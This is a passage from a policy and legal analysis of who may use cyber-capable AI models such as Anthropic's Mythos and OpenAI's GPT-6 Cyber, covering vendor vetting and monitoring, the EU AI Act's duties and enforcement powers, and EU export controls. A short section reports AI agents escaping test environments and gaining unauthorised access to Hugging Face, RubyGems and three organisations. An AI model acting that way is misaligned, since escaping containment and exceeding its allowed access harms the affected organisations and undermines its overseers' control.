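OpenAI's published criteria for Daybreak do not include nationality or ownership, although "risk considerations" could cover either. OpenAI's contract forbids customers from helping sanctioned entities.

Identity checks may help enforce the country rules. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* suggests that such checks could stop people in restricted countries from using shared consumer accounts. But the policy it describes does not apply to business accounts, where one subscription can have hundreds of users.

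### Monitoring and withdrawal of access

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse. These records can include a customer's source code and unfixed flaws, so a foreign bank that joins has to trust an American company with details of its weaknesses. Some customers are exempt from this retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control, where automated monitoring would still check the records.

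Cloud resellers complicate decisions about access. On one of Google's cloud services, the customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location. The programme normally requires that Anthropic's staff can review alerts from automated monitoring, but Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet allow this. Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers that are already exempt from data retention.

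OpenAI also monitors use, and approval for Daybreak does not exempt a customer from data retention. OpenAI made GPT-6 Cyber check in more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets customers pass their access on to others. A security firm needs Anthropic's separate approval for each service it sells using the programme. The firm's staff may use Claude to test a client's systems and deliver a finished report, but Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which the client can prompt the model. OpenAI has a partner programme for firms that want to build its cyber models into their products.

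Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's contract goes further, allowing the company to suspend or terminate access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for the security of its services or its business, even if the customer has broken no rule. Customers can also lose access by accident. On Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its user limit in the two higher tiers loses access to the programme in every workspace until it removes the extra users.

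### Which commitments are binding

The contracts impose much stricter obligations on the customers than on the companies. An OpenAI customer warrants that everything in its application is true and must report any material change. If someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limit on its liability. Government bodies that cannot legally accept such a clause are exempt.

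Customers get no assurance of lasting access. OpenAI warns that a purchase or commercial agreement does not guarantee approval. A European utility that built its security testing around GPT-6 Cyber could suddenly lose access and have little basis to sue, unless it had negotiated better terms.

Published policies bind the companies only weakly, because the companies can rewrite them. Anthropic's reasons for refusing access disappeared from its page within weeks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it lets them revise those frameworks and gives foreign applicants no right to use a model.

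Public pledges are even weaker. Anthropic wrote in June that it intended to expand "much further" geographically, but it named no country or date. A government in Latin America could remind the company of that statement but could not enforce it.

### Whether the companies should decide

The companies have good practical reasons to choose their users themselves. They know what their models can do, see how customers use them, and can change a filter within days. A licensing office would have to get most of that information from the companies. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access would be very fast for an export licence.

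Under this system, Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, according to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security. This shows that the chosen organisations made good use of the models, but not that Anthropic chose the right organisations. A flaw also stays dangerous until someone fixes it, and Anthropic describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck.

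A common complaint is that the AI companies now pick winners in the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of Glasswing's launch partners, compete with security firms that had to wait for access. Amazon and Google, also launch partners, have invested in Anthropic and resell its models. Anthropic could fairly answer that a small first group had to include the companies whose software runs on the most machines, though this good answer in April had become weaker by September. The October rules for smaller testing firms address much of the complaint, at least for firms that can provide the required documents.

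Some researchers object that the limits hurt the people they are meant to help. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA, they feel Daybreak Blue leaves them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the protections removed. OpenAI's 2.0% figure partly supports this objection, but it comes from a test made up of offensive requests, so it doesn't show much about Blue's value for reading malware or checking a patch.

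Organisations that need more access can apply for Red, but independent researchers cannot. Anthropic's higher tiers are also closed to individuals. This is a drawback, because independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies miss. The companies' best argument for excluding them is that a lone user has no employer to supervise them or control their devices.

Applicants also have little recourse against a mistake. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a researcher complains that OpenAI's system accepted their identity document but then declared their account ineligible, even though Anthropic had approved them immediately. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not escalate the case. One post cannot show how common such errors are. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which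 helps if they can work out what was wrong with their application.

A company that sells access has a financial reason to approve customers, but it may also refuse foreign ones because it fears bad publicity or another order from Washington. These motives have little to do with whether a particular hospital should have the model. An outside body could weigh that question with less at stake, but to be useful it would need the companies' data and enough trust from several governments. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation with public- and private-sector members might be ideal for this kind of work, but six months later it merged Glasswing into its own programme.

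## What the EU AI Act requires of companies that supply these models

The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for companies that supply AI models in the EU, but it gives nobody there a right to use one, so a developer that refuses to supply its model to a German hospital does not break the Act. The duties depend on whether the company has placed the model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Most cyber-capable models of 2026 clearly meet this test, because their developers also sell the same models to the European public with stronger safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview was the hard case, because Anthropic supplied it only to selected organisations.

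The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but barely changed the duties of model developers. Those duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

### Models with systemic risk

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks competently, and other companies can build it into their products. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

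The Act classes the most capable of these as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. Under the definition reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a systemic risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the EU market, for example through widespread harm to public security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the abandoned US control on model weights. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4 exceeded the EU threshold in 2023, so the Mythos and Astra models almost certainly do too.

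A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold. It may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, so a compact model trained intensively on exploits could be included. A model that could only write exploits might fall outside these rules because it would not be general-purpose. This gap is small for now, since the best-known cyber models are general models with different safeguards or extra training.

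### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Articles 53 and 55 from the amended Act. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. They also need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties:

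- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level" from its development, supply or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The second duty matters most for access, because a developer can reduce risk by choosing its customers carefully. It covers only risks to the EU, so a developer could fulfil it while ignoring risks elsewhere, such as an attack on a power grid in Brazil.

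Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative can be a subsidiary or a specialist firm. It checks that the developer has fulfilled its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why, but it cannot decide who gets the model.

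### Cyber offence in the Code of Practice

Article 55 does not explain how to test a model's hacking ability or how much risk is acceptable. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts prepared in 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral among the signatories. Meta has not signed.

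Cyber offence is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. The Code's definition of cyber offence covers models that make large, sophisticated attacks much easier to carry out or much more damaging. Its examples include automated discovery of flaws and exploit generation, so the definition closely matches the main ability of a cyber-capable model.

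A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, normally by defining levels of capability. It then tests the model, adds safeguards, and may supply the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels suit this method well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no comparable cyber threshold, so the company has to set its criteria in another document. Both companies judge the risk themselves and report their judgement to the AI Office, which does not approve the model before launch.

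The Code treats restricted access as a safeguard. According to Mondaq, the measures the Code suggests include staged access, vetted users, supply only through an API, monitoring for misuse and limits on releasing model weights. Mondaq notes that Anthropic's handling of Mythos fits this description. A developer that keeps a dangerous model from most European organisations can therefore present its refusal as compliance with EU law.

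Signatories also promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. A European testing agency could benefit from this, but the developer chooses the evaluators, and the access is for testing the model, not for repairing software.

Signing a code of practice does not stop the Commission from finding that a developer has broken Article 55. The 2026 regulation's preamble says such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies with the Act. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies by some other adequate means.

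### What counts as placing a model on the market

Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. A company does this if it supplies a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The Act sets no minimum number of customers and does not require the model to be offered to the public.

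Providing remote access to a model also counts as placing it on the market. *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists APIs as one way to do so, alongside downloads and physical copies. The server's location makes little difference under the AI Act, unlike under US export rules.

The Commission published guidelines on these concepts in July 2025. They are not binding, so a court could read the Act differently, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

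### No European users

Semafor reported that none of the first organisations with access to Mythos Preview was based in the EU, so Anthropic had probably not placed that model on the EU market in April.

If Anthropic's contract allowed an American launch partner's security team in Dublin to use Mythos, that would look like supply for use in the EU. The Act does not settle this directly, but a regulator would probably look at whether the contract covered the European office. One engineer logging in on a business trip to Paris should not count as supply for use in the EU.

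The developer can also bring the model into the EU through its own products. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system sold in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends this to internal use that is essential to services for others. If Anthropic sold Claude Security, its code scanner built on Mythos 5, to European businesses, it placed Mythos 5 on the EU market even if no European customer could send the model a prompt.

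PPC Land reports that, under the guidelines, a developer stays responsible for its model when another company builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. A developer that wants to stay outside the Act therefore needs to write the exclusion into its contracts. If another company ignores the exclusion and brings the model to Europe, that company takes on the developer's duties.

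In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and it mostly stopped mattering who had received Mythos 5 itself. The Act regulates models, and adding a filter to a model does not make it a different model. Once Anthropic sold Fable 5 in Europe, the underlying model was on the EU market, and Anthropic had to assess the risks of the less protected version as well. Anthropic could argue that the two versions are separate models, but its case would be weak because its own announcements described them as the same. The same reasoning applies to GPT-6 Astra with reduced refusals. Mythos Preview had no public version, so whether Anthropic had placed it on the market depended on who received it.

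### ENISA alone as a tester

Suppose ENISA is the only organisation in the EU with access to a model. The simple argument that the model has been placed on the EU market is that a company has supplied it to a user in the EU, and that this can be a commercial activity even if the supply is free and the user is a public body.

Letting a European agency test a model probably does not, by itself, count as placing it on the market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, says that handing over a pre-production unit for testing does not count as placing it on the market. A finished model that American customers already use is not much like a pre-production unit, but its developer may still be deciding whether it is safe enough for Europe. It would also be odd if a company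 took on the full duties of a supplier merely by letting a European agency examine its model.

The answer changes if ENISA uses the model to find flaws in software that European governments rely on. ENISA is then using the model for its ordinary purpose, and Article 2(8) does not protect testing in real-world conditions. The written agreement with ENISA and what its staff actually did would therefore be important evidence. The Commission's confirmation in September that ENISA had Mythos 5 made little practical difference to Anthropic, because Fable 5 had already been on public sale.

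### Fifty European companies under contract

If a developer gives fifty European banks and power companies access to its model under contract, it places the model on the EU market when it supplies the first customer. This is true even if it vets the customers, gives them free credits or supplies them through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

EU product law does not usually require a product to be on general sale to count as placed on the market. A factory machine built for a single customer counts, and its maker must meet the safety rules. The best counterargument is that a closed programme for defenders is more like a research partnership than a sale. But a bank that uses a model to test its payment system is doing its ordinary business, not helping to develop the model.

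The June expansion of Project Glasswing fits this case. According to the Financial Times, it included organisations in seven EU countries. From the day the first of these organisations could use a Mythos model, Anthropic needed an authorised representative and had to comply with Articles 53 and 55 for that model.

### What the Commission has stated about Mythos

The Commission has taken an interest in Mythos but has not publicly settled the market question. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model*, citing Courthouse News, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed it was seeking information on the model's systemic risks under the Act. The headline probably overstates this by calling it a formal inquiry. The article describes a model that had not yet launched, which suggests it dates from before August, and the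 Commission had no formal power to demand answers before then.

In September the Commission declined to discuss particular model versions or their availability in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German technology site Heise. The Commission's interest in Mythos's risks is equally consistent with a belief that the Act already applied and with preparation for a later European launch.

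### Models that have not been released

The Commission told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that developers must meet these duties from the day the main training run begins until they retire the model. This fits Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by Open Future (2025), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have yet to agree on how far the AI Office can act against a model that its developer is still testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around concepts such as placing a product on the market.

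The two positions are consistent if a developer intends to sell the model in Europe, because it must then assess the model's risks throughout development to fulfil its duties at launch. If the developer never offers the model to Europeans, the positions conflict, and the Commission's broad view has weak support because Article 2 covers developers that place models on the EU market.

This matters because models being tested can attack real companies. In July OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. If the Act required that report, the Commission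 must think the Act covers at least some incidents during testing.

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office has four main powers over developers of general-purpose models.

| Power | When the Commission may use it | What it can require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request (Article 91) | To check whether a developer complies | Documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code |
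| Corrective measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate; safeguards against a systemic risk require an evaluation that raised serious concern | Compliance, new safeguards, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | When a developer breaks the rules intentionally or negligently | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

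The 3% limit is the higher one for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer can be fined for ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation or failing to carry out a corrective measure. The Act calls the Article 93 measures requests, but the threat of a fine makes them close to orders. The Commission can also use outside experts to conduct evaluations.

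Withdrawal can end remote access for every account in the EU, but it works badly for weights that customers already hold. A company can also reply that it has shut the model down and is now using a different one, a problem that Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised with Soares.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This is again the broad reading, which a developer could challenge for a model with no European users. The Act does not generally require developers to get the Commission's approval before launching a general-purpose model.

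The 2026 regulation gave the AI Office stronger tools to enforce the rules on AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model. The office can inspect and seal premises in the EU, and can impose repeated penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. But the rules on AI systems require little of an ordinary chatbot or coding assistant, and the new tools do not extend the Commission's powers over the underlying model.

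### Why the Act cannot make a company supply Europe

Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission obtain information, test a model, and have its developer make it safer or take it off the market. They do not let the Commission order a developer to accept a European customer. The Act has no equivalent of a compulsory licence, which some countries use to let other companies make a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent.

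The Act's closest equivalent to a power to compel access is an evaluation under Article 92, which can force a developer to open its model to the Commission. But the Commission may use that access only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. It could not share the access with a European hospital that wanted to scan its own network. The developer might also avoid the evaluation by never placing the model on the EU market, so the threat of fines could give a cautious company another reason to stay away.

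The Commission seems to understand that it cannot order companies to supply these models. Its July action plan on AI and cybersecurity consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models such as Mythos, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). The Commission also negotiated for months, which it would have had little need to do if it could have ordered Anthropic to supply ENISA.

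The powers may still help in a negotiation. Anthropic and OpenAI sell many products in Europe and have good reason to stay on reasonable terms with a regulator that can ask difficult questions about any of those products. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was confirmed about five weeks after the powers began, but the talks were well under way before the powers began, so the timing is weak evidence that they led to the access.

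Other EU law also does little to require companies to supply these models. European courts have occasionally required a dominant company to supply a competitor with something indispensable. But a bank that wants to test its systems does not compete with Anthropic, and several similar models exist, so it is hard to call any one of them indispensable. Even a successful claim could not override a US order forbidding the supply.

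### Military, defence and national-security uses

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. For example, the Act does not apply to a system that a French intelligence service uses only for espionage, or to one that NATO uses only to protect military networks.

The exclusion applies only to models supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer that supplies the same model to a defence ministry and a bank still has all the duties that come with supplying the bank. It could not cite an army's use of the model as a reason to withhold its test results from the AI Office. The exclusion also does not cover police work or a power company's ordinary defence against hackers, even though an attack on the power grid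 could threaten national security.

The exclusion refers to AI systems and does not mention general-purpose models. If a developer's only EU customer were a defence ministry, Articles 53 and 55, read literally, would still apply to the model, even though the ministry's system built on it is excluded. That would be a strange result, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a court would probably extend the exclusion to the model. This matters little for Mythos 5 or Astra because both have civilian customers in Europe.

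### The information requests of August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August, and 29 August was a Saturday.

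Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set covered copyright and transparency, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

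The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, who represents AI developers in the EU. That title could mislead a recipient, because the 2026 rules on AI systems let a company decline to answer a "simple" request. But Mondaq describes requests to model developers as legally binding, and Article 101 allows fines for ignoring them.

In October Virkkunen linked the requests more openly to the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office wrote to both companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The topics Virkkunen listed match those in the August safety requests, so these may be the same letters. The matter, which Euronews called the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, could force the Commission to explain its position on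 models still in testing.

An information request does not mean a company has broken the law. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called the requests "a necessary first step" but said they were not enough to enforce the Act. The Commission could next evaluate the models, which would require people who can test their hacking ability. It was adding 38 staff to the AI Office in July, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), but those staff also have to supervise every other kind of risk.

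### The cyber-evaluation consortium

The AI Office has hired a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to help with cyber testing, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The consortium also includes the consultancy Wavestone and France's national testing laboratory, LNE. Capgemini will model new cyber-offence risks, build evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and assess models when the AI Office asks.

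This should make the Commission less dependent on developers' own test results. etailment reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The testers also need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, as the UK's AI Security Institute had for its Astra tests. The developer can provide that version voluntarily, or the Commission can try to obtain it under Article 92.

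Consultancies that advise businesses on AI and security may have commercial ties to the developers whose models they assess, so the AI Office will need strict rules on conflicts of interest. LNE is less likely to have such conflicts because it is a public laboratory.

ITPro suggests that the consortium could lead to mandatory audits before developers deploy their most capable models in the EU. The Commission can already request an evaluation of a model that is about to launch, although its authority to insist on one is disputed. Making every developer wait for an audit would probably require new legislation.

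## EU export controls and licensing by member states

The AI Act applies to models that companies supply inside the EU. Exports from the EU fall mainly under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which controls dual-use items. Companies can export an ordinary general-purpose model to most customers outside the EU without a licence. They may need one for a tool built specifically for attacks, and a national authority can also require one for a particular sale because of how the customer might use the model.

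The best-known cyber-capable models are American, so for now the regulation matters mostly to European organisations that pass on access to them. It would matter much more if a European developer built a comparable model.

### When access counts as an export

Sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU is an export. So is "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people or companies outside the EU. If model weights count as software or technology, a Paris developer exports them by emailing them to Dubai or by giving a customer there a download link. Whether weights do count is as unclear in EU law as in US law.

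It is harder to say whether the developer exports the model by answering queries from Dubai. US officials have advised that remote use of hosted software is not an export, but the EU has no common answer. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), written for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, reports that states disagree on who the exporter is, which step triggers the licence requirement, and whether using software without downloading it is an export.

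The narrow reading fits the text better, because the customer receives the model's answers, not the model itself. But "making available" is a broad phrase, and the narrow reading would let a spyware company avoid licensing by keeping its program on its own server. The regulation's preamble suggests that "harmonised interpretations" could settle how the rules apply to the cloud. National experts were still discussing electronic transfers and the definition of "exporter" in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Until they agree, a developer in one member state might need a licence for a service that a competitor in another can sell without one.

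A model's answers can themselves be exports. If a model in Paris sends a working exploit to Dubai, software has left the EU under either interpretation. The export needs a licence only if one of the controls below covers the exploit.

The EU defines exports by location and has no general equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. If a Chinese engineer opens the weight files in the developer's Paris office, no export has taken place. A separate rule covers technical assistance to residents of non-EU countries visiting the EU, but only for items on the control list and only when certain weapons or military uses are involved.

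Suppose a German bank uses an American model hosted in Virginia and shares its login with a contractor in Dubai. The model was never in the EU, so the bank has not exported it from there, although it has probably broken its contract with the developer. If the bank arranged for the developer to supply the contractor directly, it might be a broker, because the regulation defines brokering to include arranging the supply of dual-use items from one non-EU country to another. The EU-wide brokering rule covers only listed items with weapons or military uses. Spain, Italy and the Netherlands have extended it to unlisted items, but France and Germany have not, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026).

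### The entries on intrusion software

Annex I of the regulation is the EU's common control list, and exporting anything on it requires an authorisation. It contains nearly the same intrusion-software entries as the American list: 4A005 for equipment, 4D004 for software and parts of 4E001 for technology.

As with the US entry, a general-purpose model probably falls outside 4D004, while a version trained further on exploits or a scaffold made only for attacks may fall within it. This depends on the phrase "specially designed", which the US rules define at length but the EU regulation does not define. National authorities in the EU therefore have more freedom to decide that a model with strong hacking capabilities meets the wording.

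Bromley and Brockmann report that some governments also think the entries cover exploits themselves, unless the transfer is part of disclosing a vulnerability. A company that develops exploits for governments and private firms told them the same. On that view, an AI developer could need a licence to send answers containing exploits abroad, even though the model itself is not controlled. Few developers could check every answer for exploits before sending it.

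Annex I exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology entries. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, or reporting it to them. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. A French security team that uses a model to find a flaw in Japanese software can send the details to the software's maker without a licence.

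The exemptions do not extend to 4D004, so they cover information about a flaw but not a tool that generates exploits. The United States has a licence exception for much of the work of penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with the client's permission, but the EU has no equivalent. Bromley and Brockmann report complaints from companies and researchers that the entries cover tools and techniques testers need.

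### Models in the public domain

Annex I does not control software or technology "in the public domain", meaning that its owner has made it available without restricting its further distribution. Ordinary copyright does not count as such a restriction. Like the American exclusion for published material, this exempts freely shared weights, even those of a model trained specially for attacks, but does not cover a hosted model whose weights stay private.

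This exclusion is part of Annex I, so it does not clearly limit the EU's powers over unlisted items. Article 4, which covers weapons and military uses, has no exemption for public-domain information, although the rule on technical assistance does. An authority could therefore argue that it may stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model. However, Article 4 depends on the intended use of a particular export, so it is poorly suited to a download open to everyone.

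### The military and weapons catch-all

A catch-all rule lets an authority require a licence for an item not on the control list. Under Article 4, the authority does this by informing the exporter, much as the US Commerce Department does with an is-informed letter. An exporter that knows of a forbidden use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

A general model could be an unlisted dual-use item, so what matters is how the customer means to use it. Article 4 applies to:

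- work on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can carry them, in any country;
- a "military end-use" if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo;
- parts for military items that someone exported from an EU country illegally.

"Military end-use" covers only three uses of an item: building it into listed military equipment, using it as production, test or analytical equipment for such equipment, or using unfinished products in a factory that makes such equipment. An army that uses a model to break into a foreign ministry's email is not obviously doing any of these. A government could argue that the EU's military list includes software specially designed for military offensive cyber operations, and that the army is using the model to develop such software. That argument is reasonable, but it requires the authority to treat an AI model as a kind of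 production equipment.

The embargo condition leaves out many armies. The EU has no arms embargo against Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, for example. Its embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989, which does not clearly fit the regulation's definition of an arms embargo.

Member states may also require a licence when an exporter merely has grounds to suspect one of these uses. Sixteen have done so, although Belgium only in part. France and Germany have not.

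### The clause on cyber-surveillance

Article 5 is a separate catch-all for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", defined as those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" using data from information and telecommunication systems. A general model does not meet this definition, even if it could help police break into a journalist's phone, but a product that combines the model with tools for secretly reading people's messages might meet it.

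The intended use must also involve internal repression or serious violations of human rights and international humanitarian law. Robbing a bank would not normally meet this condition. According to the preamble, items used purely for commercial purposes such as network security generally do not carry the risks the clause is meant to address.

Bromley and Brockmann found no report of any member state using Article 5 to demand a licence, or of any company notifying an authority under it. They suggest its narrow wording may be the reason. Article 5 is therefore unlikely to control many AI models unless the EU changes the text.

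### National control lists

Article 9 offers a much easier way to control a cyber-capable model. A member state may, without the other members' consent, require a licence for any unlisted dual-use item for reasons of public security or human rights. It could write an entry for model weights or for remote access to models with a certain level of hacking ability, though a control on remote access would depend on what counts as an export.

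Nineteen of the 27 member states reported measures under Article 9 in May 2026. Germany's national entries include quantum computers, chip-making technology and monitoring centres for intercepted communications, but its entries for computers and their software do not mention AI models. A developer in another member state would have to check its own country's list, because the lists differ and governments can change them quickly.

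A national entry can also have effects in other member states. Under Article 10, if the Netherlands put a type of AI model on its list and the Commission published the entry, the French authority could require a French developer to get a licence to export the same type of model. The authority would first have to inform the developer of a concern about public security or human rights. The Dutch entry would not automatically bind every exporter in France.

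### Who grants a licence

Member states, not the Commission, issue export licences. An exporter applies to the authority of the member state where it is established, such as the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) in Germany. If an exporter with no base in the EU sends controlled software from a Frankfurt data centre to Dubai, BAFA decides on the licence, because the software is in Germany. A licence from one member state is valid for exports from anywhere in the EU.

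An individual licence covers one customer and normally lasts up to two years. A global licence can cover several customers or countries. The regulation also has general authorisations, which let any exporter that meets their conditions supply certain countries without applying for each sale. The widest, EU001, covers most of Annex I for Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States.

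Most transfers between member states need no licence. Only the sensitive items in Annex IV always need one, and these do not include the intrusion-software entries. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, SIPRI, 2025) recommends adding more surveillance tools to that annex. A member state may also require a licence for a transfer within the EU if it knows that the item will then be exported from the EU and that export would need a licence.

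### A French developer with three customers

In a hypothetical case, a French developer has two products, a general model and an attack package for penetration testers. The package consists of a version of the model trained further on exploits and a scaffold that runs it against a network. The French authority decides that 4D004 covers the package, and the developer gives each customer a copy to run on its own machines.

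| Customer | General model | Attack package |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German bank | No licence | No licence; the sales documents must warn that exporting the package from the EU is subject to control |
| Japanese ministry | No licence, unless a catch-all applies | EU001 covers it; the developer notifies the French authority that it is using EU001 |
| Gulf security firm | No licence, unless a catch-all applies | Individual or global licence from the French authority |

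For an individual licence, the Gulf firm would normally have to state how it would use the package. French officials would consider the risk that the firm would pass the package on, along with France's foreign policy and international commitments. They would also weigh the firm's clients heavily, since a firm that tests the security of local banks is a much safer customer than one that works for the secret police.

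Other member states could influence France's decision. If the developer kept the package on a server in Ireland, France would have to consult the Irish authority, and an Irish objection within ten working days would bind France. If Germany had previously refused an essentially identical sale, France would have to consult Germany but could still approve the sale if it explained its decision to the other member states and the Commission. The developer might also argue that the sales were not essentially identical because its new model differed too much from the one in the sale Germany refused.

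If the developer hosted the package in Paris and the Gulf firm only logged in, the firm could use it without a licence unless France considers remote access an export, although some of the exploits it received might still need one. This makes little sense as security policy, because the firm could do almost as much damage with a login as with its own copy. Hosting does let the developer cut off access by closing the account, which it could not do once the firm had a copy.

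Suppose the developer of the general model suspects, but does not know, that the firm wants software for spying on dissidents. If the product counts as an unlisted cyber-surveillance item, an Italian developer would need a licence on that suspicion alone, because Italy has adopted the stricter version of Article 5. France has not, so a French developer would have no duty to notify the authority until it was aware of the intended use. Ten member states have the stricter rule, though Belgium has it only in part.

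A developer should not avoid asking questions. A BAFA leaflet quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) warns German exporters that deliberately ignoring obvious signs may count as awareness.

### Why new EU-wide entries are slow

The Wassenaar Arrangement added the intrusion-software entries in 2013 in response to reports, after the Arab uprisings of 2011, that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. The EU copied the entries into its own list in 2014. The drafters were thinking of companies that sell spyware for secretly taking over phones and computers, which helps explain why the wording fits a general-purpose AI model badly.

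Wassenaar members decide by consensus, so any of them, including Russia, can block a new entry on the control lists. Bromley and Maletta conclude that the group's ability to lead on new controls is limited in the current international environment. Even willing members would have to agree on how to define a cyber-capable model. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training would miss small specialised models, while one based on hacking tests would need regular updates.

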